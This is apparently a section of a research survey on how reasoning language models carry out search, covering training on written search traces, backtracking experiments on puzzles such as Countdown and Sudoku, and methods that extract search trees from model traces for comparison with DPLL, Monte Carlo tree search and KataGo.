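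The first difference between a reasoning trace and an explicit sampler is what happens to rejected text. An explicit sampler deletes it, so the next proposal depends only on the text before the cut. In a trace, the failed attempt stays in the context, and every later token depends on it. Keeping the failed attempt can help. Yang and colleagues' agent avoids repeating itself because it can look up what it has tried, whereas Metropolis-Hastings has no memory and may propose the same bad suffix many times. It can also do harm if an error in the abandoned attempt influences the next one. The balance argument for Metropolis-Hastings no longer applies in either case, because it requires the chance of moving between two texts to depend only on those two texts.

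The targets in this section are distributions over whole outputs, and a trace that uses "wait" five times is a single output. A model that matched the power distribution exactly could still write traces with no backtracking, and a model trained to the filtered optimum would backtrack as often as the base model's correct traces did. We could not infer from either fact what rule governs backtracking within a trace.

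Finally, nothing guarantees that reinforcement learning will teach a model the sampler's acceptance rule. Metropolis-Hastings at power 4, with the base model as proposal, accepts a new suffix half as likely as the old one with probability 1/8, and its convergence depends on that probability. A reasoning model writes "wait" with whatever probability it learned in training. A model that abandons good lines of reasoning too readily can still earn full reward if it later returns to them.

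## Training experiments with known search traces

Researchers can test which search rules a network can learn by training it on searches that follow a known rule. They can then check how closely the trained model follows the rule, whether reinforcement learning changes it, and whether the model would have done better without it. Most of these experiments use small models and puzzles such as Countdown, because a program can generate half a million searches for a puzzle and check every step the model writes.

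### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Stream of Search (SoS)*, in which they wrote out whole search trees as text. In one of their Countdown puzzles, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. The search version lists five first moves, expands each in turn, and after thirty other states finds 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The text records which state the search is examining, where it moves next and whether it has reached the goal, but not the scores the program used to rank the states, so a model has to learn some substitute for them.

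Twelve search programs, all versions of breadth-first or depth-first search, generated the training data. Each was guided by one of two rough estimates: how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, or how far it is from a factor of the target. Only 57% of the 500,000 searches succeeded. One model with 250 million parameters was trained on these searches, and another of the same size was trained on a clean solution to every puzzle. On new puzzles, the search model solved 51% and the clean-solution model solved 26%. But each model got one output per puzzle, and the search model's outputs were far longer, so the comparison does not show that searching is the better use of computation.

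Gandhi and colleagues then tried to identify which of the twelve programs their model was following. For each puzzle, they counted the states that the model and a program had both visited, and divided by the larger of the two totals. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, with depth-first search guided by the sum, and lowest, at 0.27, with a breadth-first program. They conclude that the model did not mainly use any one strategy. The result is ambiguous even though tidy traces and a list of only twelve candidates make this about as easy as reverse-engineering gets. A model that picked one of the programs at random for each puzzle would overlap moderately with all of them, and so would a model that had combined them into a new strategy.

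Two methods of further training with feedback on correctness added 5 or 6 percentage points. One, STaR, has the model write many traces, keeps those that reach the right answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. The other, a form of reinforcement learning, also rewards short traces. The improved models solved about 36% of the training puzzles on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the twelve programs could solve. The 4% is better evidence of new ways of searching, because another of the twelve programs might have solved many of the puzzles in the larger group.

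### Depth-first traces against direct solutions

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking models with direct-solution models using equal compute. For Countdown, they trained a 17-million-parameter backtracking model on depth-first searches of 500,000 puzzles. A direct-solution model of the same size was trained only on the correct solution paths for the 285,000 puzzles that the search had solved. At test time, the backtracking model generated one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct-solution model was evaluated by best-of-n, meaning it generated $n$ short independent solutions and passed if any was correct.

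Long traces require many arithmetic operations because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The attention computation for a trace of $T$ tokens grows with $T(T+1)/2$, so one trace of 4,096 tokens needs about eight times as much attention computation as eight samples of 512 tokens.

The direct-solution model did better than the backtracking model at every budget on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku boards, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

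Qin and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku takes 50 to 60. An independent sample must get every move right in one pass. If each of three moves has a 30% chance of being right, about one sample in 37 succeeds. If each of 50 moves has a 90% chance, only about one in 194 does. A solver that backtracks can fix a bad move and keep the good ones.

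They tested this by changing the depth. In a stacked version of Countdown, the player must make the fifth number from the first four, then the target from the remaining four. The direct-solution model's lead shrank in this version and disappeared at some budgets. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells narrowed the backtracking model's lead for 38-million-parameter models, but the results for smaller models were unclear. The Sudoku test is weaker evidence because any gap tends to narrow when a task gets easier for both models.

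Another explanation for the Countdown result is that the teacher was poor. The depth-first program discarded states that looked too far from the target, sometimes including the right one, and solved only 57% of the puzzles. The Sudoku program, which also used seven standard human techniques, solved 97–98%. The Countdown backtracking model was already close to its teacher's level and did not improve when made larger, up to 144 million parameters, while the direct-solution model kept improving with size. So the Countdown result is partly due to imitating a bad search, but that probably does not fully explain it. In the stacked game, the same kind of teacher has to succeed twice and presumably solves fewer puzzles, yet the backtracking model caught up.

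Which model does best on Countdown also depends on whether a checker is available to pick out the correct sample. When Qin and colleagues instead took the most common answer among the samples, the direct-solution model did hardly better than with a single attempt.

Two changes to the traces helped the backtracking model. Training on a mixture of 32 strategies brought it close to what perfect execution of those strategies would achieve, but still below the direct-solution model. Leaving out one intermediate step of each search, so that the model had to work it out without writing it, raised the number of test puzzles solved from 102 to 124 out of 200. The paper calls this result comparable to the direct-solution model's, while a blog post by Qin and colleagues reports that the direct-solution model still does somewhat better at larger budgets. After training on the shortened traces, the model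 could look one step ahead without writing that step, so a state missing from a trace may still be one that the network considered.

Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same puzzles. The backtracking model reached nearly 70%, well above its teacher's 57%, and its pattern of mistakes became less like that of depth-first search. The direct-solution model solved about 42% on the first attempt, but extra samples helped it much less than before. The puzzles it had learned to solve on the first attempt were ones it could already solve within 64 samples, which is what sharpening would produce. The backtracking model's gain looks more like a new strategy, but beating the teacher does not prove that, because an imperfect imitation of depth-first search already produces many variations, some better than the original, and GRPO may have reinforced the better ones.

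### Why priming changes what reinforcement learning achieves

How much an ordinary language model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on its starting point. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

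They looked for four behaviours in the traces: verification (checking a result), backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, especially verification and backtracking. To test whether this caused the difference, they first primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of Countdown traces that displayed chosen behaviours. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real traces, left Llama at 30–35%, so the extra length did not explain the improvement.

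The formula for the filtered optimum in the previous section suggests that priming works by making a habit common enough to reinforce. The formula multiplies the frequency of a habit by how much more often traces with that habit succeed. If one Llama trace in a thousand backtracks, and such traces succeed three times as often, the ideal trained model backtracks in three traces out of a thousand. The actual model may backtrack even less, since training sampled only four attempts per puzzle and would rarely have included one that backtracked.

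Surprisingly, Llama did just as well when the priming traces showed the behaviours but ended in wrong answers. Rewards in later training seem able to correct the answers as long as the model already produces the behaviours. These results do not show that each of the four behaviours matters, because every behavioural priming set included backtracking.

When Llama was primed with backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining together, reinforcement learning strengthened the first two and reduced the other two. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each survived when the priming data paired them with backtracking alone. If a behaviour fades during training, that is therefore weak evidence that it was useless.

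Gandhi and colleagues also traced the difference to pretraining data. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the behaviours, had a model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning only when it had trained on the pages with the behaviours. Such pages were uncommon even in text chosen for mathematics.

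Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of checking phrases would show a decline in verification, even though the model still recognized the right combination and stopped there.

### How much backtracking to teach

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the starting data to test whether more of it helps further. Each training trace enters a fixed number of wrong branches, returns each time to the last valid decision, and ends at the solution. Models imitated these traces and then went through reinforcement learning on the same task. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, where the model has to find the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another. The table gives final accuracy in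 percent.

| Backtracks per training trace | Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | Countdown, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 3B | Sudoku, Qwen 7B | Sudoku, Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks, with none for Arc-1D, one for Countdown, and five or more for Sudoku. The Countdown result is the most solid because it held for all three models they tried and later for the newer Qwen3.5-2B, which scored 47.6% with one backtrack and 35.2% with none. Qwen 3B's Sudoku scores, which go from 14 to 0 to 29 to 0, look more like unstable training than a smooth optimum. The Sudoku traces also averaged more than 7,000 tokens, close to the output limit, which may have affected the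 scores.

Qwen 3B reached 47.9% on Countdown when trained with reinforcement learning alone. It scored lower when it first imitated clean solutions or traces with three backtracks. On Arc-1D, reinforcement learning alone reached only 23.4%, compared with 90.1% when the model first imitated clean demonstrations. Those demonstrations contain no backtracking, so the gain can't have come from learning to backtrack. It presumably came from seeing the transformation rules.

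The model ends up using a different number of backtracks than its starting data contains. An example with one backtrack takes only a few lines, but the Countdown model that started from such examples averaged about 800 tokens per answer, against 109 for the model that started from clean solutions. It had probably learned to backtrack as often as needed.

No program can list every branch of a mathematical search, so Cai and colleagues had a stronger model insert one error and a recovery from it into each worked solution. Training on these solutions raised a very small Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark from 20.8% to 25.7%, which is encouraging but preliminary.

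### Keeping track of the tree

When a model backtracks in ordinary text, it writes "let me try something else" without saying which earlier state it is returning to. In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested whether this matters. They trained two versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same best-first searches, written in two formats. Only one format numbered every state and marked each new state with its parent's number. The tasks were stacking blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct plans but reducing the reward slightly for each state the search had expanded.

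The parent numbers raised success from 97.3% to 100% on blocks, from 94.9% to 100% on the grid, and from 85.9% to 89.6% on Sokoban. Searches also became shorter, by about 17% in Sokoban. Without the numbers, the model solved fewer problems than an external best-first search in which the same language model scored one state at a time without access to the history. The external search had an advantage because a program computed the result of every move.

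Parent numbers raised the success rate mostly by helping the model read its solution back from the trace after the search was over. Kang and colleagues counted failures in which the search had reached the goal but the model then wrote out the wrong plan. In Sokoban, these made up 71% of failures without parent numbers and 45% with them, or about 10% and 5% of all puzzles. Other failures rose from about 4% to 6% of all puzzles. The count for the unnumbered format is generous, though, because it includes any path that could be pieced together from visited states.

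Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, describe a related weakness in transformers trained on complete solver traces. The models let the route to a state influence their decision to continue or go back, even though whether the state is a dead end depends only on the state itself. They also struggle to gather facts about the current state from scattered places in the text.

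### A search that written traces did not teach

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) reports a failed attempt to teach a model to solve cryptarithms by training it on search traces. In these puzzles, symbols replace the digits, each operator sign stands for an unknown operation, and the numbers may be written backwards. The only clues are a few example equations. A backtracking program solved 71% of the puzzles. Patel wrote out the program's searches in eleven styles and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on them by training a small set of added weights, but the model solved no more than 7% with any style.

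The model often drew the wrong conclusion from correct arithmetic. In one trace it needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, then stated that nothing matched and dropped the candidate. Across the common types of elimination line, the arithmetic was right 97–100% of the time, but the conclusion was right only 16–57% of the time. Patel attributes this to the training text, where every conclusion follows evidence that supports it, so the model can reproduce the wording of a conclusion without learning to check the evidence. Dropping a candidate is presumably also a good guess, since most candidates in a search fail. Reinforcement learning could not fix the problem because the model almost never solved a real puzzle, which left almost no successes to reinforce.

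Giving the model the full symbol-to-digit key raised its accuracy on 42 puzzles from 3% to 57%, while giving it half the key raised accuracy only to 5%. Patel takes this as proof that the model failed because it had to search. The result shows that the model could do the rest of the task, but the key also removes most of the difficulty. The test therefore does not distinguish a general inability to search from a search that was too big.

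The size of the search space is a serious alternative explanation. A cryptarithm has up to about 50 billion combinations of digits and operations, and the model had 7,680 tokens. Four-number Countdown has only 1,152 search paths, and several models learned to search those from written traces. The title's claim is therefore too broad. Patel took the puzzles from a competition whose winning team had its model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 equation patterns with their possible solutions, then check those solutions against the other equations in a short depth-first search. This is still a search, over a much smaller tree, although Patel describes it as memorisation and verification instead.

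Patel's results on another task suggest that a model learns better from traces containing a search it can carry out. The model had to infer a rule for changing strings of eight bits. Training on hand-written traces that jumped to the right rule produced about 5% accuracy. Training on the model's own successful traces raised accuracy from 53% to 68% and nearly eliminated answers that ran out of tokens. A person who already knows the rule tends to leave out the work of finding it when writing a trace.

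### From taught models to untaught ones

These experiments can show what a network learns from written searches and which habits reinforcement learning then amplifies. They add examples of trained networks to theoretical results such as Yang and colleagues' proof that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from reward. They cannot show what a large reasoning model does without written searches to copy. Even when a model has been taught to search, knowing the source of its traces does not reveal its internal procedure.

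A trained model can also get the right answer from a trace that makes no sense as a search. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained models on A\* searches through mazes and checked every step the models wrote. The link between a valid trace and a correct plan weakened as the mazes got harder. *Position* (2025) reports that further training on correct answers improved accuracy without necessarily making the traces more valid, even in models that had learned from traces belonging to other problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), scrambling the words in the first part of each training trace reduced accuracy on school mathematics only gradually.

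Mismatched traces had a much worse effect in Cai and colleagues' experiments. They paired each question with the trace and answer from another question, and reinforcement learning then achieved almost nothing. In one resulting model's output, "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution" was followed by a step back, a claim to have found a match, and an expression the model had never worked out. The results probably differ because *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* changed only the traces, so its models could still learn how questions relate to answers, while Cai and colleagues mismatched the answers too.

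Of these experiments, Cai and colleagues' reinforcement learning without demonstrations comes closest to showing untaught behaviour. On most tasks the model reasoned in a straight line, with no backtracking. On Countdown it did make repeated attempts, but it usually restarted the whole calculation instead of returning to the step that had gone wrong. In one example, asked to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8, it computed 2 × 14 + 45 + 17 + 8 = 98, rejected it, tried two other combinations, and then computed the same sum again. This looks more like rejection sampling than depth-first search, and the model made little use of the failed attempts still in its context. Restarting takes little extra computation on a puzzle as shallow as Countdown, so the reward did little to favour a better strategy.

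## Search trees extracted from written traces

The training traces of large reasoning models usually do not come from a known search program, so researchers reconstruct a search tree from the text of each trace. They then compare the trees across models or with the behaviour of explicit search algorithms.

### From text to tree

Extracting a search tree requires splitting the trace into steps, finding the earlier step that each one builds on, and labeling the move between them. Another language model usually does this, and people check a sample of its output by hand. The study mentioned earlier, of GPT-OSS-120B playing a four-in-a-row game, used the same method.

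In ReJump, the method of Zeng and colleagues, the result has two layers. The tree layer is the search tree of partial solutions. The jump layer lists the order in which the trace visits them and gives each move one of three labels: calculate (derive a new step), verify (return to a step to check it) or backtrack (return to a step to try something else from there). The invented trace for 3, 11, 11 and 12 has seven states:

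| State | Partial solution | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 11, 11, 12 | – |
| 2 | 11 + 11, with 3 and 12 left | 1 |
| 3 | (11 + 11) − 12, with 3 left | 2 |
| 4 | ((11 + 11) − 12) × 3 = 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 11/11, with 3 and 12 left | 1 |
| 6 | 3 − 11/11, with 12 left | 5 |
| 7 | (3 − 11/11) × 12 = 24 | 6 |

The trace has nine moves: three calculations from state 1 through 2 and 3 to 4, a backtrack to 1, three calculations through 5 and 6 to 7, and a verification that goes from 7 to 1 and back. The verification goes to state 1 because ReJump treats any check that does not redo a particular earlier step as a check against the original problem.

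Six measures summarise the two layers:

- **Solution count** is the number of end points in the tree, here 2.
- **Jump distance** is the average number of links between one attempt's end point and the next one's. From state 4 to state 7 it is three links up and three down, so 6.
- **Success rate** is the share of attempts that are correct, here one half.
- **Verification rate** is the share of moves that verify, here 2 of 9.
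- **Overthinking rate** is the share of attempts that come after the first correct one, here 0.
- **Forgetting rate** is the share of traces that derive the same end point twice. This trace doesn't.

Jump distance is the most useful of these for telling search rules apart. Two different complete attempts at the Game of 24 are 2, 4 or 6 links apart, depending on whether the solver changes only the last operation, the last two or all three. Plain depth-first search, which changes the last operation first, would average about 2.4 links, while attempts drawn independently at random would average close to 6. QwQ-32B averaged about 4.1 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus about 3.4.

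Both averages are probably too low for traces that contain several attempts, because traces with only one attempt seem to count as 0. In a Sudoku experiment, a selected set of traces averaged 0.71, even though two different end points are always at least 2 links apart. So when these models give up on an attempt, they often change more than its last operation. This rules out plain depth-first search, but not a depth-first search that uses an estimate to abandon bad openings early.

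### How far to trust the extracted trees

Zeng and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to write out the tree for each trace, then prompted it again to list the moves. They tested this on the Game of 24 with 82 trees of known shape. Gemini wrote a trace to fit each tree, people corrected the traces, and Gemini then extracted trees from them. The extracted trees scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, based on how many states must be inserted or deleted to turn one tree into the other. The moves also scored 0.94, based on how often one kind of move followed another.

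This was an easy test, because the same model wrote and read the traces, and it wrote each one from a tree. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the extraction, the score for moves fell to 0.67.

The check on real traces is more informative. People inspected trees from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and judged 81% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and 80% of those from QwQ-32B to be correct. So about one tree in five contained an error, even though most of the problems need only one or two approaches.

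A more serious problem is that the extraction rules can make other strategies, such as rejection sampling, look like tree search. Whenever a solver abandons one attempt and starts another, the prompt requires a backtrack to the state that the new attempt builds on. If a solver using rejection sampling starts afresh and happens to begin with 11 + 11 again, the Game of 24 prompt merges this step with the earlier 11 + 11. The fresh start can then appear in the tree as a precise return to {3, 12, 22}. A backtrack label therefore doesn't show that the model returned to a state it had kept track of.

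Zeng and colleagues reworded their prompts and found that the measures varied about as much across wordings as across repeated runs of the same prompt. But every wording kept the same rules, so this test could not reveal this problem. A better control would be to paste several independent solutions together and see how much backtracking the extractor reports.

### What the trees show across models and training

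DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy on the Game of 24, but DeepSeek-R1 tried more candidate solutions, made longer jumps between them, and got a smaller share of them right. All five models in the comparison, which date from 2025 or earlier, sometimes repeated failed attempts. An explicit search program avoids this by keeping a list of what it has tried. Reasoning models have all their earlier attempts in context but don't reliably use them to avoid repeats.

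Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to be the least deliberate of the five, exploring little and checking rarely. However, Zeng and colleagues had capped its output at 1,048 tokens, partly because of the cost, and with a cap of 10,000 it solved every Game of 24 problem. The lower cap may partly explain its direct route to (3 − 11/11) × 12, described earlier.

Comparing ordinary language models with reasoning models bears on whether training only sharpens what a model already does. DeepSeek-R1 solved more Game of 24 problems than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B solved more than Qwen2.5-32B, but the share of correct attempts within a trace was about the same. The reasoning models did better because they made more attempts and more varied ones. This result is compatible with the finding that RLVR reduces variety across samples, because a model can write similar traces every time while each trace contains many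 different attempts. The result also fits rejection sampling well, since a rejection sampler improves by making more guesses rather than better ones.

Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5-14B and a version of Qwen2.5-14B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics, distillation passed on the pattern of moves more clearly than the shape of the search tree.

| Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | Before distillation | After distillation |
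|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, tree shape | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| MATH-500, pattern of moves | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Game of 24, tree shape | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Game of 24, pattern of moves | 0.873 | 0.905 |

The distilled models explored and checked more than before, but the share of correct attempts often fell. This trade-off could help on the Game of 24, where a model can make many wrong attempts and still succeed, and hurt on MATH-500. Putting examples of DeepSeek-R1's traces in the prompt had a similar effect. With each added example, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash backtracked and verified more like DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy and tree shape showed no clear trend.

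Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on both tasks, but it made jumps longer for Qwen3-1.7B on the Game of 24 and shorter for Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Training therefore seems to have reinforced whatever worked on each task rather than a general habit of exploring, which should have made jumps longer on both. However, this evidence comes from only one small model per task.

The trees can also help in choosing among sampled answers. Zeng and colleagues sampled three traces per Game of 24 problem and kept the one with the longest jumps, which gave QwQ-32B an accuracy of 82%, compared with 76% for a majority vote. On Sudoku, keeping the trace with the shortest jumps raised Grok 3 Mini Beta's accuracy from 91% to 96%. However, they chose whether to favor long or short jumps separately for each task, and the Game of 24 result does not show that long jumps helped, because a trace with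 many distant attempts may simply be one in which the model kept working.

### When does a search count as systematic?

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models explore without covering the ground. They call a state a dead end if it is not a goal and the solver can reach nothing new from it. An exploration is systematic if it meets three conditions:

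- **Validity:** every move is one that the problem allows.
- **Effectiveness:** the exploration reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity:** no visited state is superfluous. Cutting out any stretch that contains it would either leave an invalid sequence or lose a goal or a dead end.

Their argument for why this matters uses a binary tree in which the solver must make $d$ decisions to reach any of $m$ solutions. At each decision, the solver has some chance of overlooking one of the two branches. If $q$ is the chance of overlooking neither, the probability of finding a solution is

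$$p = 1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q=0.9$ and ten solutions, the formula gives over 99.9% for 5 decisions, 77% for 20 and 15% for 40. A careless solver would therefore look almost perfect on shallow problems with many solutions and fail on deeper ones. The formula assumes the solver misses each solution independently. In a real tree, solutions share branches and one oversight can hide several of them, so the true numbers are lower.

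Lu and colleagues tell models to write each step in a fixed notation that an ordinary program can check, so nobody has to guess what counts as a step. However, this instruction may change how a model reasons. They sort the errors they found into eight types.

| Type of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The model considers a state the problem does not allow, such as using a number twice |
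| Procedure omission | It skips part of the space or stops too early |
| Incorrect backtracking | It returns to the wrong state |
| State revisitation | It tries the same thing again |
| Infinite self-loop | It repeats the same few steps without end |
| State staleness | It reasons from values that have since changed |
| Execution error | It gets a calculation or lookup wrong |
| Unfaithful conclusion | Its answer does not match its own trace |

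Two of their examples come from the Game of 24 with 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet computed 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times, until it ran out of tokens.

To measure coverage, Lu and colleagues asked six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write out every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six found a smaller share of them, and the share began to fall sooner in smaller models.

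This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 did not reliably search exhaustively. It is weaker evidence that they searched badly when one answer was enough, because the definition is suited to exhaustive depth-first search and penalises sensible shortcuts. If a solver writes down {3, 12, 22}, judges it hopeless and goes straight back, the state still has untried moves, so it isn't a dead end. Cutting it out loses nothing, so the visit is superfluous under the necessity condition. A good value function therefore makes a search look more like wandering. The best strategy in Azarmehr and colleagues' analysis, which generates a successor and discards it if it looks no better, would fail this test constantly.

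### DeepSeek-R1 beside a logic solver

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three conditions such as "A is true" or "B is false". The solver has to find values for the variables that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. The classic algorithm, DPLL, is a depth-first search with deduction. It sets one variable, works out which other values must follow, and goes back to an earlier choice when a clause can no longer be satisfied.

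In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on about 5,000 random problems with up to ten variables. Random problems are hardest at around 4.27 clauses per variable, where about half have a solution. On these problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 dropped to about 10%. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on them than the other four models were on easy problems.

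Among problems that had a solution, the other models did better when more combinations of values worked, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly depended on this. A solver that guesses whole combinations and tests them should do better when more of them are correct, so the result is evidence against DeepSeek-R1 using simple rejection sampling. It doesn't rule out that strategy, because ten variables have only 1,024 combinations and a solver with enough attempts would do well regardless of how many were correct.

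Hazra and colleagues annotated traces by hand and found much of DPLL, a backtracking algorithm for Boolean satisfiability, in those from DeepSeek-R1. The model assigned variables, worked out the consequences, detected contradictions and backtracked, sometimes jumping several levels to the choice that had caused the contradiction. GPT-4o made one greedy pass and never backtracked.

DeepSeek-R1 also used textbook shortcuts, such as starting with the variables that appear most often. Some of this looks recited, because in one trace it began looking for clauses with a single condition, then wrote that every clause had three. When the same kind of problem was worded as a menu that had to suit everyone's tastes, its search became less orderly. If it had learned a general search procedure, the wording should have mattered less. Hazra and colleagues conclude that its ability still depends on familiar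 formats.

The model made two kinds of error that a DPLL program does not. It often stopped before covering the whole tree. In one case, it declared a solvable problem impossible because every path it had tried led to a contradiction, although it had left whole branches untried. It also lost track of its position in the tree. After backtracking past the point where it had set variable 3, it kept reasoning as if that value still held. A DPLL program restores the earlier state when it backtracks, but abandoned values remain in the model's context and can mislead it, as they did here.

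The trace analysis is qualitative. It identifies the parts of DPLL that appear in the traces but doesn't measure how often DeepSeek-R1 makes the move DPLL would make next. That measurement is needed to say that the model runs something like DPLL.

### Traces beside Monte Carlo tree search

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, from January 2025, made an early comparison with explicit search on a single mathematics problem. Two searches used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved this problem in 8 of 128 ordinary attempts. The searches scored a partial solution by having the model complete it 128 times and counting how many completions reached the known answer.

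Monte Carlo tree search produced a repetitive trace that jumped around. It even left states with a value of 1.0, from which every completion had succeeded, probably because the algorithm is biased towards rarely visited options. A best-first search modelled loosely on A\* backtracked less often, and mostly at a few key steps.

The paper then compares these with traces from three early reasoning models. The trace from OpenAI's o1 changed direction abruptly, returned to the same points and repeated itself, much like the Monte Carlo tree search trace. The trace from an early version of DeepSeek-R1 was smoother and included more self-checking. The Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking trace was also smoother, but the model once got a check wrong and returned to the start. The paper suggests that o1's training probably included examples of search.

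A resemblance to Monte Carlo tree search on one problem is weak evidence that a model's training data contained search. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from reward alone to reconsider its steps, so a trace can look like search without any search in the training data. The resemblance is also loose, because repetition and sudden changes of direction could just as well come from a model that has lost track of its reasoning. Monte Carlo tree search is distinctive because it leaves a good option when it has seldom tried the others, and identifying this in a trace would require the model's estimate of how good each option was.

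Bai and colleagues made a much larger comparison in August 2026. They used 600 Go life-and-death problems, in which a player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. In one version, models chose the first move from four options, and in the other they had to find it on the open board. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each trace into a tree of moves, with a judgment such as "win" or "lose" at the end of each branch. Two experts checked 300 of the results and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the property being checked.

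The main score, SearchE, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{SearchE}=100\,\big(0.5\,(1-W)+0.3\,F+0.2\,(1-R)\big)$$

$W$ is the share of the tree that lies under wrong first moves. $F$ is 1 if the correct move was the first one explored in the trace and 0 if not. $R$ measures how late the correct move came up. It is 0 if the move was first, 1/4 if it was second of four, and 1 if it never appeared.

For comparison, plain Monte Carlo tree search and KataGo were run on the same problems with a budget of 200 simulations each. Plain Monte Carlo tree search starts with no preference among moves, while KataGo, a strong Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Each cell of the table gives accuracy in percent, then SearchE.

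| | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 / 39.9 | 27.8 / 26.4 | 34.0 / 32.9 | 4.4 / 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 32.3 / 38.3 | 17.0 / 19.1 | 33.7 / 34.3 | 5.3 / 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (summaries) | 80.0 / 47.3 | 65.0 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 36.5 | 19.0 / 15.4 |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | 33.0 / 35.8 | 5.0 / 13.1 | 22.0 / 30.8 | 1.0 / 13.4 |
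| KataGo | 97.0 / 96.9 | 49.0 / 53.3 | 58.0 / 57.0 | 43.0 / 41.5 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that most models search much more like the unguided program, Monte Carlo tree search, than like KataGo. The scores support this, but the similarity reflects a lack of guidance more than a shared Monte Carlo method, since both the models and the program were close to having no preference among the options. A solver that gave equal attention to all four options, in random order, would average 0.25 for $1-W$, 0.25 for $F$ and 0.625 for $1-R$, for a SearchE of 32.5. On the hard problems with four options, every model scored between 31 and 37.

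Accuracy fell sharply without the four options. Kimi-K2.5 went from 52% to 28% on easy problems and from 34% to 4% on hard ones. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model had shown little skill on the hard problems even with the options. KataGo's accuracy also fell, from 97% to 49% on easy problems, perhaps because it looks for the best move on the whole board. The drop therefore reflects more than how well a model generates its own options.

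The open version also shows how much the results depend on the design of the score. On hard problems, every model found the right move more often than Monte Carlo tree search did, yet only Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher SearchE. Monte Carlo tree search got 12.4 of its 13.4 points from the last term, which rewards having the correct move anywhere in the ranking. It tries dozens of first moves, so the correct one is usually among them. A trace that never mentions the correct move scores 0. Bai and colleagues computed the programs' scores from how often each first move was visited and the models' scores from extracted trees, so small differences between programs and models are hard to interpret.

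SearchE also correlated with accuracy at 0.87 or above under all five sets of weights they tried, so the exact weights matter less. But the correlation is partly built in. A model that recognises the right move immediately will explore it first and spend most of its effort there, so it will score well on both SearchE and accuracy with hardly any search. SearchE therefore measures knowledge of Go shapes as well as how the search is organised.

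Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best SearchE score among the language models, but its score comes from summaries. On easy open problems, those summaries contained about two candidate moves, while Kimi-K2.5's full traces contained more than six. Gemini may have searched more selectively, or the summaries may have left out failed branches, which would also raise SearchE.

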